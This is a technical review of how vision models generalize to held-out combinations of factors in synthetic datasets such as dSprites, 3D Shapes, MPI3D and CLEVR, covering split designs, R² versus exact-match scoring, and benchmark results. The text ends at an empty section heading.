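# How Vision Models Handle Unseen Combinations of Known Factors in Controlled Synthetic Datasets

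## Datasets with known factors and what it means to hold out a combination

Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on a new combination of familiar properties. For example, a vision model trained only on pictures of small red cubes, large red spheres and small blue spheres generalizes compositionally if it correctly describes a large blue cube. Much of the research on this ability uses synthetic image datasets, where a program makes every picture from a short list of settings. Each setting that the program can adjust independently, such as an object's size or the colour of a wall, is a factor. A combination fixes several factors at once (small, red, cube), and the combinations form a grid with one axis per factor. Since the experimenter knows the whole grid, they can keep chosen cells out of training and test the model on exactly those cells.

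### Images as the output of a function

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) compares 17 learning methods on datasets with known factors. The paper describes image generation as x = g(y), where y is a list of factor values, g is the renderer and x is the image. The list is short, often five to seven numbers, while a 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288. The model learns a function f that takes the image and returns the factor values, so the ideal f is the inverse of g.

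This relies on two assumptions. The renderer g must be injective, meaning that no two settings give the same picture; otherwise the image does not determine the answer. And g must stay the same between training and testing, so that only the choice of y changes. A model that had inverted g would then be right on every cell, whichever cells it had trained on. But training constrains f only on the images it includes, and many functions agree on those images and disagree elsewhere. Testing on the missing cells is a way to find out which of these functions the model learned.

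### Four datasets

| Dataset | Kind of image | Factors, with number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | drawn, flat, black and white | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| 3D Shapes | rendered room with one object | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | photographs, plus two rendered copies | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints 40 each | 1,036,800 per version |
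| CLEVR | rendered scenes with 3 to 10 objects | for each object: shape 3, size 2, material 2, colour 8, and a position | 100,000 |

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains images of white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background. It lists colour as a sixth factor, but colour has only one value. Every combination occurs exactly once, so the number of images is 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) also includes every combination exactly once. Its images show a single object in a three-dimensional room, with orientation varying from −30 to 30 degrees.

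MPI3D contains real photographs. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) mounted 3D-printed objects on a robotic arm inside a closed, evenly lit box and photographed every combination of factors. (They write that there are four shapes, but they list six, and the total number of images is only correct with six.) They also rendered every combination twice, once as realistically as they could and once in a simplified style.

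The copies let them check how well renderings can substitute for photographs. They trained six methods that learn an internal code from unlabelled images, and measured how cleanly each code separated the factors. Codes learned on either set of renderings transferred poorly to the photographs. Renderings were more useful for choosing a method and its settings. On the photographs, choices based on performance on the realistic renderings beat random ones 72% of the time, and choices based on the simplified renderings did so 78% of the time. These experiments didn't measure accuracy on held-out combinations, but they suggest that rankings of methods carry over from synthetic images more readily than trained models do.

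Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR* to test systems that answer questions about pictures, such as "How many red cubes are there?" Their program samples a scene at random, places the objects so that none intersect, jitters the lights and camera, and renders the result in the 3D software Blender. There are too many possible scenes to list. One object can take 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 forms, so even ignoring position, three objects allow 152,096 different sets, more than the number of images in the dataset, and ten allow more than 28 trillion. To hold out a combination from CLEVR, an experimenter therefore changes the program's rule for sampling objects, instead of leaving entries out of a finished list as with the other three datasets.

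### Four ways to split a grid

A split is the rule that assigns each combination to training or testing. The table below uses five sizes and three shapes. The circles in each group of three stand for square, ellipse and heart, in that order. Filled circles are training combinations, and open circles are test combinations.

| Size | Random | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
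| 1 (smallest) | ● ○ ● | ● ● ● | ● ● ● | ● ● ● |
| 2 | ● ● ○ | ○ ○ ○ | ● ● ● | ● ● ● |
| 3 | ○ ● ● | ● ● ● | ● ● ● | ● ● ● |
| 4 | ● ● ● | ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ | ● ● ○ |
| 5 (largest) | ● ○ ● | ● ● ● | ○ ○ ○ | ● ● ○ |

Interpolation means testing on factor values within the training range that were left out of training, here sizes 2 and 4. Extrapolation means testing on values outside that range, here sizes larger than any in training. In a composition split, every value occurs in training, but some combinations do not. For example, the model has trained on hearts and on sizes 4 and 5, but never on a heart of size 4 or 5.

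In a grid with one image per cell, the test images of a random split are, strictly, unseen combinations too, but the gaps follow a different pattern from those in a composition split. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), which still uses all four datasets, defines the held-out combination over only the factors that matter for the task. For example, 3D Shapes has 1,500 images of a small blue cube of one particular size and shade, one for each combination of floor hue, wall hue and orientation. A random split that trains on 30% of all images keeps about 450 of these for training, while a composition split that withholds the small blue cube keeps none. Schott and colleagues accordingly treat the random split as the in-distribution baseline. The distance between the held-out images and the training images also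 matters, and Camposampiero and colleagues propose an index, c, to set this distance.

When a dataset has several factors, withholding a few values of each can remove most of the images. For extrapolation on dSprites, Schott and colleagues withheld two of the six scales, eight of the 40 orientations, and seven of the 32 values of each position. An image stays in training only if all four factors lie inside their allowed ranges, which leaves 4/6 × 32/40 × 25/32 × 25/32, or 32.6% of the images. Their interpolation split withholds the same number of values from each factor, so the two training sets are equally large and the amount of data cannot explain a difference in score. Their composition split trains only on images where the orientation, the horizontal position or the vertical position takes one of its lowest few values, which make up 26.1% of the dataset, and tests on the rest.

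Separating interpolation from extrapolation presumes that factor values have a linear order, and some do not. Hue and orientation are circular, so they have no end to extrapolate beyond, as Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) stress in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*. When Schott and colleagues withheld the last two of ten hues in 3D Shapes as extrapolation, those hues arguably lay between the eighth and the first. In MPI3D, the object colours are red, green, blue, white, olive and brown, coded 0 to 5, and the benchmark withholds white (3) for interpolation and brown (5) for extrapolation. Schott and colleagues say they avoid splitting factors that lack an intuitive order, but these six colours have no obvious order. Part of the interpolation test on MPI3D therefore requires a model to identify a colour that was missing from training.

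To score the predictions, Schott and colleagues use the R² score, computed separately for each factor i:

R²ᵢ = 1 − MSEᵢ / σᵢ²

MSEᵢ is the mean squared error for factor i on the test images, and σᵢ² is the variance of that factor over the full dataset. A perfect model scores 1. A model scores 0 if its mean squared error equals the factor's variance, as it would if the model always guessed the mean and the factor had the same distribution in the test images as in the full dataset.

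Held-out images are often not spread like that, and the score can fall well below zero. If the five sizes in the table are coded as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, their variance is 0.125. In the extrapolation split, a model that predicts 0.5, the largest size in its training data, for every test image has a mean squared error of about 0.156 and an R² of −0.25. A model that always predicts the training mean, 0.25, scores −2.25. Schott and colleagues clip negative values to zero in their plots, so these two failures would look the same. Camposampiero and colleagues instead report exact-match accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if every attribute is right, so their figures are not comparable with R² scores.

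### Why photographs do not allow the same test

If a model trained on web images fails on a photograph of a melted apple, the pairing may have been missing from its training data, but the lighting may also be odd, the apple half hidden, or the caption wrong. In a collection of hundreds of millions of images, it is difficult even to establish that the pairing was absent. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a web dataset of roughly 400 million captioned images. Most cells of the table were empty, and "melted apple" and "tiny seat" were among the pairs rarely or never found. No experimenter chose these gaps, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other ways in which rare photographs differ from common ones.

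Johnson and colleagues made a similar complaint about earlier question-answering benchmarks. A wrong answer could come from poor recognition, poor reasoning or missing common sense, and a system could answer correctly by relying on a bias in the questions. For example, it may answer "snow" when asked what covers the ground because people tend to ask that when it has snowed.

With a known grid of factor combinations, an experimenter can train one model on a random selection of cells and another on a selection with a block missing. Both models have the same architecture and train on the same number of images from the same renderer. If only the second model fails on the block, the missing block caused the failure. The labels are also exact, so annotation errors cannot be mistaken for model errors.

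This inference depends on a sound grid, however, and dSprites has a known flaw. A square rotated by 90 degrees looks the same, so no model can recover its orientation from the image. Schott and colleagues found that their best models scored only about 0.70 to 0.95 on the random split of dSprites. When they restricted rotations to less than 90 degrees, most models scored close to 1. Scores still dropped sharply on the interpolation, extrapolation and composition splits, so the ambiguity explains the imperfect baseline but not the failures on withheld images. Uselis and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the hearts. MPI3D's objects are also symmetrical, but Gondal and colleagues arranged the arm so that its joints never turn an object about its own axis of symmetry.

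### Growth of the grid and the shortcuts that gaps create

A dataset can include every combination of its factors only when the number of combinations is small. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) explain in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that k factors with n values each make nᵏ combinations. Ten factors with ten values each make 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A billion images would cover at most a tenth of these, and at most a hundredth if there were an eleventh factor with ten values. A photograph can easily have more than ten factors, since it may show several objects, each with its own shape, colour, material and pose.

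Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, concluded that datasets would have to be exponentially large to deal with the variety of real images, which they called clearly impractical. They allowed that medical scans may be an exception because their context varies little (the pancreas is always close to the duodenum).

Whether this growth in combinations matters depends on how a model learns. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations but only a hundred individual values, and a model that learned each factor separately would need evidence about those hundred. Ten images could show them all if every factor took its first value in the first image, its second value in the second, and so on. But colour would then perfectly predict shape, size and every other factor, so a model could use colour to identify shape and still be right on every training image.

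Leaving out a combination also creates a correlation between factors, though a weaker one. In the composition split above, shape and size are unrelated in the full grid because every shape occurs at every size. Once the hearts of sizes 4 and 5 are removed, the average size in training is 2 for hearts and 3 for the other shapes, and a large object is never a heart. Schott and colleagues describe this as selection bias. The factors are independent in the renderer, and the choice of training cells creates the correlation. Using shape as a clue to size lowers a model's training error, but it biases the model's size estimates for large hearts downward.

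Johnson and colleagues observed the effect in CLEVR. In their training scenes, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan, and spheres could be any of the eight colours. The test scenes swapped the palettes for cubes and cylinders. Their best system's accuracy on questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder fell from 85% to 51%. That system, a 2016 design, combined a convolutional network for the image, a recurrent network for the question and an attention mechanism between them. All the systems did about as well as before on spheres, whose colours had not changed, so the swap had not made the scenes harder in general.

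A system that relied wholly on the training palettes would have got every swapped cube and cylinder wrong. This one scored 51%, so it was evidently detecting the actual colour some of the time and inferring it from the shape the rest. Its accuracy on questions about the material of the same cubes and cylinders fell much less, from 90% to 81%, and the other systems' accuracy on these questions did not fall. Metal and rubber had occurred with every shape and every colour in training, so neither shape nor colour predicted the material.

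## Supervised models tested on unseen values and combinations

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models and tested them on combinations of factor values withheld from training, to find out whether the models recover the rule that turns factors into images. Their benchmark came out in 2021 and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. Camposampiero and colleagues later based their choice of architectures on it, and *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) reuses its composition split for 3D Shapes and MPI3D.

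### The methods and the task

All 17 methods end with the model taking an image and predicting a number for every factor, including categorical ones such as shape and colour.

Most of the methods are fully supervised, so they learn from images labelled with their factor values. The simplest is a multilayer perceptron, which treats the pixels as one long list. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. The benchmark includes a plain convolutional network and the much deeper ResNet and DenseNet designs, some of them pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Other methods have a geometric assumption built in. For example, CoordConv gives each filter the coordinates of the pixels it is applied to, a spatial transformer learns to shift and rescale the image before processing it, and a rotation-equivariant network produces features that rotate with the image.

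The remaining methods learn an internal code with few or no labels, then train a small supervised network to read the factors from that code. One of them, the β-VAE, compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, with a penalty that encourages the parts of the code to be independent. Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and permutation contrastive learning use weak supervision, which means they train on pairs of related images, such as two images that differ in only a few factors, without labels for the factors. These methods aim to learn a disentangled representation, in which separate parts of the code correspond to separate factors. If size and shape each had their own part of the code, a new pairing of the two should be no harder to read than a familiar one.

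Schott and colleagues tested these methods on dSprites, 3D Shapes, the MPI3D photographs and their own dataset, CelebGlow. CelebGlow consists of faces generated by a neural network called Glow, with properties such as smile and hair colour adjusted in steps. These factors are directions inside the trained network and are less cleanly separated than a renderer's settings.

### What each split withholds

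Training sets contain about 30% of the images in each dataset, and the rest are for testing. The interpolation and extrapolation splits reach this figure by removing a few values from each of several factors. In 3D Shapes, removing two of the ten values from each of the three hue factors leaves 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the images, and also removing some sizes and orientations lowers this to roughly 30%.

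The composition split puts an image in the training set if at least one of a chosen set of factors has a low value, and in the test set otherwise. The training set therefore has no images in which all the chosen factors have high values. Different choices of factors produce rather different tests.

In dSprites, the rule covers orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Training includes shapes that are both far to the right and far up, but only at the lowest few orientations. Every pair of factor values therefore appears in training, and only certain triples are new. In MPI3D, the rule covers only the two joints of the robot arm. To keep about 30% of the images for training, the low band on each joint must span six or seven of the 40 positions. At least one joint is within its band in every training image, so the missing combinations are pairs of positions in which both joints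 are beyond their bands.

The MPI3D composition score therefore measures whether the model can handle unfamiliar arm poses, which can also put the object in parts of the picture where it rarely or never appeared in training. It doesn't measure whether the model could recognize a red cone after seeing only red cubes and blue cones, because the model has trained on every object colour with every shape, size, camera height and background.

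In all the composition splits, each test image also closely resembles a training image. For example, changing one joint of the arm from a high position to a low one turns a test image into a training image. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that when a split removes one corner of the grid, as these do, a test image can share all but one of its factor values with a training image. These splits are therefore among the milder tests of composition.

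### Results on each dataset

Schott and colleagues conclude that all the methods struggled to learn the underlying mechanism, regardless of supervision or architecture, and that they generalized worse on more realistic datasets than on artificial ones. This holds for the benchmark as a whole, but results vary greatly between individual datasets.

On 3D Shapes, the models largely succeeded at composition and interpolation, and clearly failed only at extrapolation. On the MPI3D photographs, they failed even at interpolation. Neither result fits the common summary that models interpolate but do not compose.

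dSprites lies between the two. On the version that limits rotations to less than 90 degrees, most of the convolutional networks scored about 0.99 on interpolation, so the drop on interpolation described earlier for this version was not general. A score that high is also evidence that these networks estimated the skipped sizes, and did not simply answer with the nearest size they had seen. About half of the interpolation test images have a skipped size. A model that was off by one step on all of those, and otherwise perfect, would have an R² of about 0.83 for size. Averaged over the five factors, its score could be no higher than about 0.97.

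Schott and colleagues offer two reasons why 3D Shapes is easy. First, the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a model can read the wall's hue from a particular spot in the image. In MPI3D, the model has to locate the end of the arm before it can identify the object's colour. Second, three of the six factors in 3D Shapes are colours. Changing a colour alters the values of the same pixels, while moving an object changes which pixels it covers. If a network has learned how pixel values relate to two neighbouring hues, it only needs a smooth function to predict the hue between them correctly.

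This explanation is plausible, but Schott and colleagues did not test it, for example by letting the object in 3D Shapes move around the room. It also implies that success on 3D Shapes requires less than it might appear to. A model can correctly infer the wall and floor hues in that dataset by reading each from a fixed spot in the image. This method generalizes to any combination of those hues, but it would fail if the camera turned far enough.

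How the benchmark codes colours may also explain part of the difference. Burgess and Kim spaced the ten hues of 3D Shapes evenly, so neighbouring codes represent similar colours. MPI3D's six object colours have no such order, so neighbouring codes can represent very different colours, and a model cannot reliably infer a missing colour's code from those of similar colours. The errors can also be large. The extrapolation split withholds the colour with code 5, and if a model mistook it for the colour with code 0, its R² for colour on those objects would be about −7.6.

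Errors in the arm's position lower the score much less. A model whose predictions for a joint were off by one step in every image would still score 0.99 on that joint. A model that does badly on MPI3D interpolation is therefore either misjudging the withheld colours or making large errors about the arm, and an overall score does not show which.

Camposampiero and colleagues had models choose among categories instead of predicting numbers. They obtained similar composition results on dSprites and 3D Shapes but significantly better ones on the MPI3D photographs. They could not isolate the cause because they also prepared the data differently and used other models. Still, the MPI3D failures are the weakest basis for a general claim about vision models. 3D Shapes and MPI3D differ in layout, kinds of factor and colour coding as well as realism, so the contrast between them does not show that photographs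 make generalization hard.

Hue complicates extrapolation on 3D Shapes because it is circular, as Tonnaer also notes. The withheld hues, 8 and 9 counting from 0, lie between hue 7 and hue 0, which is red. A model that blended smoothly between the colours it knew would wrongly give them codes between 7 and 0. The correct codes keep rising after 7 and then drop to 0 at red, but nothing in training shows where that drop should be. The failure on hue is therefore partly a result of numbering a circle as if it were a line. Object size isn't circular, so it is a fairer test of extrapolation.

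### When one factor is out of range

A low extrapolation score could have two causes. The model might mispredict only the factor whose value is new, or the new value might also disrupt its predictions of the other factors. For example, a model trained on small and medium objects might get the size of a large red cube wrong but its color and shape right, or it might get all three wrong.

Schott and colleagues separated these possibilities by using test images in which exactly one factor was outside its training range. They scored that factor and the remaining factors separately, and compared both scores with those on the random split. They call a model modular if it still predicts the familiar factors correctly. The models were fairly modular. Scores for the familiar factors stayed close to their usual level, and most of the error came from the out-of-range factor. Its predicted values tended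 to shift towards the values seen in training.

Scoring the factors separately matters because the ordinary extrapolation score mixes easy and hard cases. On dSprites, an image enters the test set if any of four factors is out of range, and about 63% of test images have only one factor out of range. Any given factor is within its training range in at least half of the test images. The table shows how this affects the score of a hypothetical model that cannot extrapolate. The model predicts every value within the training range correctly and otherwise predicts the largest value in the training set.

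| Factor in dSprites | Test images with this factor out of range | R² on all test images | R² on only those out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 49% | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Horizontal position | 32% | 0.92 | 0.77 |

This model's predictions stop at the edge of the training range for both factors, but it scores 0.92 on position and 0.58 on size. Stopping at the edge lowers the position score only slightly, because positions are finely divided and the withheld range is short. It lowers the size score much more, because there are only six sizes and two are withheld. A model that cannot extrapolate at all can therefore still score 0.9 on position, and scores for different factors are not directly comparable.

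The modularity result rules out the explanation that models fail because any unfamiliar value disrupts the entire prediction. It also suggests that models could handle new combinations, since a model that predicts colour correctly despite an unfamiliar size should also be able to do so despite an unfamiliar pairing. This evidence is inconclusive because the test changes one factor at a time, while 37% of the extrapolation images on dSprites have two or more factors out of range. In a composition split, no individual value is new, so errors can't be attributed to a single unfamiliar factor. If a model has learned to use shape as a clue to size, a new pairing of shape and size can cause errors even though the model has seen both values many times.

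### Disentangled codes and the oracle

In this benchmark, unsupervised and weakly supervised encoders designed to separate the factors generalized no better than ordinary supervised networks. Such encoders should have an advantage if the difficulty is that networks mix their factors together.

Schott and colleagues also measured disentanglement, the extent to which each part of an encoder's code depended on a single factor. Disentanglement scores correlated with performance, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.63, which in a linear fit would account for about 40% of the variation in performance. Encoders with better-separated codes therefore tended to predict more accurately, although as a group these encoders did not outperform supervised training. The correlation does not establish that separation caused the improvement, because an encoder that trained well for other reasons, such as a better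 choice of settings, could have both a better-separated code and more accurate predictions.

To see what ideal separation would achieve, they replaced the learned code with an oracle encoding, which perfectly separates the true factors by construction. Predictions from the oracle encoding generalized almost perfectly. The final step, from code to factor values, is therefore not the obstacle, because with a good enough code it can be learned from the same incomplete grid and still work on the withheld cells.

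The oracle, however, already contains the answer and leaves the readout almost nothing to learn, so the experiment does not show that a better disentanglement method would solve the problem. A real encoder has to compute that code from pixels, and it is also trained on only part of the grid. It may separate size from shape on every training image and still mix them on a large heart, because training never penalized it for doing so. A high disentanglement score on familiar images therefore does not guarantee that the encoder will behave the same way on new ones. The experiment moves the problem from the readout to the encoder, whose task is as hard as the original one.

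### Small images and coarse grids

The benchmark includes a random split of about the same size, so if a network succeeds on that split and fails on another, the choice of cells must have caused the failure. This is evidence that the network did not learn a full inverse of the renderer, but it does not show what the network learned instead. Success is even harder to interpret, because a rule such as "read the wall colour from the top corner" would pass every test that can be built from 3D Shapes.

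What counts as interpolation depends on how finely the dataset divides each factor. In dSprites, neighbouring positions are one thirty-first of the range apart, and neighbouring sizes are a fifth. MPI3D has only two object sizes, so there is no size between them to test, and only one of its three camera heights lies between the other two. The benchmark has no measurements between these steps, so it cannot be used to measure how wide a gap a given network can interpolate across.

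The images are also much simpler than ordinary photographs. The models received them at 64 by 64 pixels, and each image in the three object datasets shows a single, unobstructed object. The models never have to match several colours to several shapes, though many of the combinations that matter in real scenes require this. The 17 methods also don't include a vision transformer, the architecture behind many later large models.

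## How the choice of held-out images changes the result

A DenseNet trained on part of dSprites can do almost perfectly on unseen combinations or get nearly every one wrong, depending partly on which combinations the experimenter withholds. Schott and colleagues withheld combinations of orientation and position, and their DenseNet had an R² score of 0.98 on the version with limited rotations. Camposampiero and colleagues withheld combinations of shape and size, and three DenseNets they trained from scratch classified none of the test images correctly. The two groups also scored predictions differently, so the choice of withheld combinations may not explain the whole difference in results. Both groups present their experiment as a test of composition.

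### Four families of split

An example grid has three factors (shape, size and colour) with five values each, which makes 125 cells. The last two values of every factor are marked. The table shows four ways to choose the test cells.

| Split | Test cells | Number | What training lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cells | any 25 cells, drawn by chance | 25 | scattered triples |
| Removed corner | a marked shape, a marked size and a marked colour together | 8 | eight neighbouring triples |
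| Removed pair | a marked shape with a marked size, in any colour | 20 | four pairings of shape and size |
| Removed range | a marked size, with any shape and colour | 50 | two sizes |

In the random split, there is only about a 2% chance that any pairing of two values is missing from training. Removing the corner leaves every pairing in training. Large hearts still occur, for example, but not in the marked colours. When the experimenter removes the pairing of "large" and "heart", the model never sees a large heart of any colour during training.

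Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) named these two kinds of test in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. In recombination-to-element, the experimenter withholds a combination that specifies a value for every factor, such as a cell in the removed corner. In recombination-to-range, the experimenter withholds every image that pairs certain values of some factors, regardless of the other factors. Camposampiero and colleagues consider recombination-to-range the more rigorous test and call corner removal shallow.

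### The index c and the split algorithm

The usual definition of compositional generalization requires only that the test combinations be absent from training. With I factors, a test image could therefore share anywhere from 0 to I − 1 factor values with its closest training image. Camposampiero and colleagues require it to share at least c values, and call c the compositional similarity index.

Their algorithm builds a split with a chosen c as follows:

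1. List the I factors that matter for the task, and mark the values at the top of each factor's range.
2. List every group of c + 1 factors.
3. For each group, ignore all other factors and remove from training every image whose values are marked on the whole group.
4. Test on the removed images.

(A comment in their pseudocode mentions groups of c factors, but the formula beside it uses c + 1, and only c + 1 produces the intended index.)

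These steps put an image in the test set if more than c of its values are marked, and in the training set otherwise. If m of a test image's values are marked, the closest training image differs from it on m − c of them, so the two images share I − (m − c) values. In the worst case, all I of the test image's values are marked and the two images share only c values.

The next table applies the rule to the 125-cell grid and gives the number of values that test cells share with their closest training cell.

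| Marked values in the cell | Cells | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | training | training | training |
| 1 | 54 | training | training | test, shares 2 |
| 2 | 36 | training | test, shares 2 | test, shares 1 |
| 3 | 8 | test, shares 2 | test, shares 1 | test, shares 0 |
| **Test cells in total** | | **8** | **44** | **98** |

At c = 2, the algorithm removes only images that combine three marked values. At c = 1, it removes every image that combines two or more marked values. At c = 0, it removes every image with a marked value, so the test measures extrapolation. If c equals I, it removes nothing and the test is in-distribution.

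The index describes the worst case, and most test images are closer than that to the training images. At c = 1, 36 of the 44 test cells still share two of their three values with a training cell. Unlike the test cells at c = 2, these 36 each contain a pair of values that never occurs together in training.

For the same reason, c alone does not identify a split. In the table of four families, every cell in the removed corner, the removed pair and the removed range matches some training cell on two factors, so c is 2 for all three. This is true even though the removed range contains sizes the model has never seen. The value of c shows which pairings or values are missing only if the experimenter has marked values on every factor and followed the algorithm.

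The index c also depends on which factors are counted. Camposampiero and colleagues run pair-wise tests, in which a model predicts only two factors and the experimenter withholds some pairings of those two from training. They assign these tests c = 1, which is correct if only those two factors are counted. If all I factors in the dataset were counted, the same split would have c = I − 1.

### Keeping the training set the same size

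In the example, the training set shrinks from 117 cells at c = 2 to 81 at c = 1 and 27 at c = 0. If accuracy also fell, the cause could be the missing pairings, or it could be fewer images and less variety. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore mark more values as c rises, aiming to keep about 60% of the images for training at every setting. In the 125-cell grid, marking four values on two of the factors and three on the other would enlarge the corner at c = 2 from 8 cells to 48, leaving 77 for training, close to the 81 at c = 1.

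This correction fails at c = 0. For every factor to have an unseen value, the rule requires withholding at least one value of each, which leaves at most 64 of the 125 cells. By the same arithmetic, the training set at c = 0 can contain at most 48% of the images in 3D Shapes and 29% in MPI3D. Camposampiero and colleagues say that the size of the training set is fixed and attribute the whole effect of c to similarity. For 3D Shapes, that attribution is reasonable when c is 1 or more, since their thresholds leave 57% to 62% of the images, but it does not hold for the step down to c = 0.

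Matching the training set sizes across values of c also changes the withheld region. On 3D Shapes, three of the ten wall hues were marked at c = 1 and eight at c = 4. Changing c therefore also requires changing either the amount of training data or the number of marked values.

### Results from more than 5,000 models

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets: dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D, CLEVR, I-RAVEN (simple shapes from a visual reasoning test) and Cars3D (renderings of 183 types of car). The models included multilayer perceptrons, several kinds of convolutional network, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches. They also tested an "explicitly disentangled" design that trains a separate network for each factor. They scored all the models by exact-match accuracy.

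No model succeeded at c = 0 on any dataset, while almost all were perfect in-distribution. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most models scored close to 100% whenever c was greater than 1 and less than I, even with about 40% of the images held out for testing, but they struggled at c = 1. On the other datasets, accuracy fell more gradually as c decreased, and models sometimes made errors even when every pairing had occurred in training.

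Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the fall at c = 1 to entanglement. Suppose a network has one code for a small cube, another for a large cube, and so on, instead of separate codes for shape and size. When c is at least 2, every shape has appeared in training with every size, so the network has a code for each pairing in the test. At c = 1, it has no code for a pairing missing from training, such as a large heart. The scores on dSprites and 3D Shapes fit this account.

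Correlation between the factors is another possible explanation. In a c = 1 training set, each image has at most one marked value, so if the shape is marked, the size and colour are not. A network could represent shape and size separately and still learn to use one to rule out values of the other. Accuracy alone does not show whether a network uses this shortcut or represents the factors jointly.

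Most of the models fail at c = 0 for a simpler reason than difficulty with extrapolation. An ordinary classifier has one output for each possible value, and training only pushes down the output for a value that never occurs. Every test image at c = 0 contains at least one such value, so exact-match accuracy is bound to be close to zero. The explicitly disentangled models are a partial exception, because they compare their codes with fixed vectors that are similar for neighbouring values. The vector for an unseen size is therefore similar to the vector for the largest familiar size. These models also failed, and their failure is better evidence of difficulty with extrapolation than the failure of the ordinary classifiers.

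### One pair at a time

The pair-wise tests, which account for more than 3,600 of the models, each withhold about 10% of the combinations of two factors' values. A dataset with five factors has ten pairs of factors, so these tests require ten models for each architecture and random seed, while the algorithm above requires one.

Accuracy under the algorithm at c = 1 was 11.6% lower on average than in the pair-wise tests. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that the algorithm withholds four times as much data and that the models have more factors to predict. Under exact-match scoring, a model that got each factor right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 81% on two factors and 59% on five. The gap could therefore arise even if the models recognized each factor equally well in both tests. The ranking of architectures was similar, with multilayer perceptrons at the bottom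 and the explicitly disentangled models at the top.

Some pairs of factors were also much harder than others when tested separately. The combination of shape and size was difficult for almost every architecture in every dataset that has both factors, while models did well on new pairings of object size and wall colour in 3D Shapes. Averaging over pairs hides these differences. For example, the larger version of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, averaged 94% on 3D Shapes across ten pairs, but most of those pairs involve a colour.

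On dSprites, shape and size were the only pair of factors tested. Of the 18 models with a single shared network, 14 scored zero and none exceeded 18%, although most were perfect on familiar pairings. The explicitly disentangled model averaged 84%, with large differences between runs. Three shapes and six sizes make 18 pairings, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Scores below that suggest that the networks had learned the shortcut described above, treating the missing pairings as impossible.

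Schott and colleagues' composition split for dSprites leaves every pairing of shape and size in the training set. A network could therefore do well on this split even if it cannot handle new pairings of shape and size.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet for up to 240 times as many steps on selected pairs from three datasets to check whether the models needed more training. Its accuracy on the withheld pairings did not improve late in training, and in some runs its accuracy on familiar pairings collapsed.

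### Scores and labels

Schott and colleagues' R² scores depend on how far each prediction is from the correct value, while exact-match accuracy ignores distance. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as with these two hypothetical models predicting one joint of the MPI3D arm, which has 40 positions:

| Model's predictions | Exact-match accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One step off in every image | 0% | 0.99 |
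| Exactly right in half the images, off by half the range in the rest | 50% | −0.43 |

The better measure depends on the factor. A small error in a joint angle is nearly as good as a correct answer, but shape codes are only labels, so the distance between code 1 and code 3 means nothing.

Ambiguous labels can also make a model seem to fail at composition. A square looks the same in four orientations, so the model has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right label. Gupta and colleagues note that the ambiguity in dSprites depends on the shape. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a heart only after a full turn, so no single relabelling of the orientations works for all three shapes. Under exact-match scoring, one factor that can't be determined from the image would make an otherwise correct prediction count as wrong, and Camposampiero and colleagues leave orientation out of the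 task.

Schott and colleagues reran their benchmark with rotations of less than 90 degrees. On the composition split, R² rose from 0.65 to 0.98 for the DenseNet and from 0.68 to 0.99 for CoordConv, the network whose filters receive coordinates. A plain convolutional network improved only from 0.33 to 0.53, and a multilayer perceptron stayed below zero. For the better networks, restricting the rotations removed much of the apparent failure to compose.

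The ambiguity may not account for all of this improvement. The original training set contains every image with one of the lowest four of 40 orientations, or with a very low value for either position. Only about ten orientations are below 90 degrees, so if Schott and colleagues kept the same four, the share of images used for training would have risen from 26% to 51%. They do not say whether they redrew the split.

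### Choosing a checkpoint

A network's accuracy on unseen combinations can rise and then fall during training, so the result depends on which saved version, or checkpoint, the experimenter evaluates. In their pair-wise runs, Camposampiero and colleagues compared checkpoints chosen by accuracy on held-back images of familiar combinations with the checkpoints that scored highest on the test set. Those chosen on familiar combinations scored 9.26 percentage points lower on the test set on average. An experimenter who selected checkpoints by test accuracy would therefore report about nine points more from the same training runs.

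They also tried validating on unseen combinations, by withholding one more combination and choosing the checkpoint that did best on it. The gap grew slightly, to 9.97 points. Accuracy on one unseen combination is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy on others. On I-RAVEN, one of the DenseNets averaged 81% on the validation combinations and 25% on the test combinations.

Schott and colleagues trained all their fully supervised networks for 500,000 steps. Using a fixed length avoids choosing when to stop based on the test set, but the score then depends on how good the network happens to be when training stops.

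### The disagreement over MPI3D

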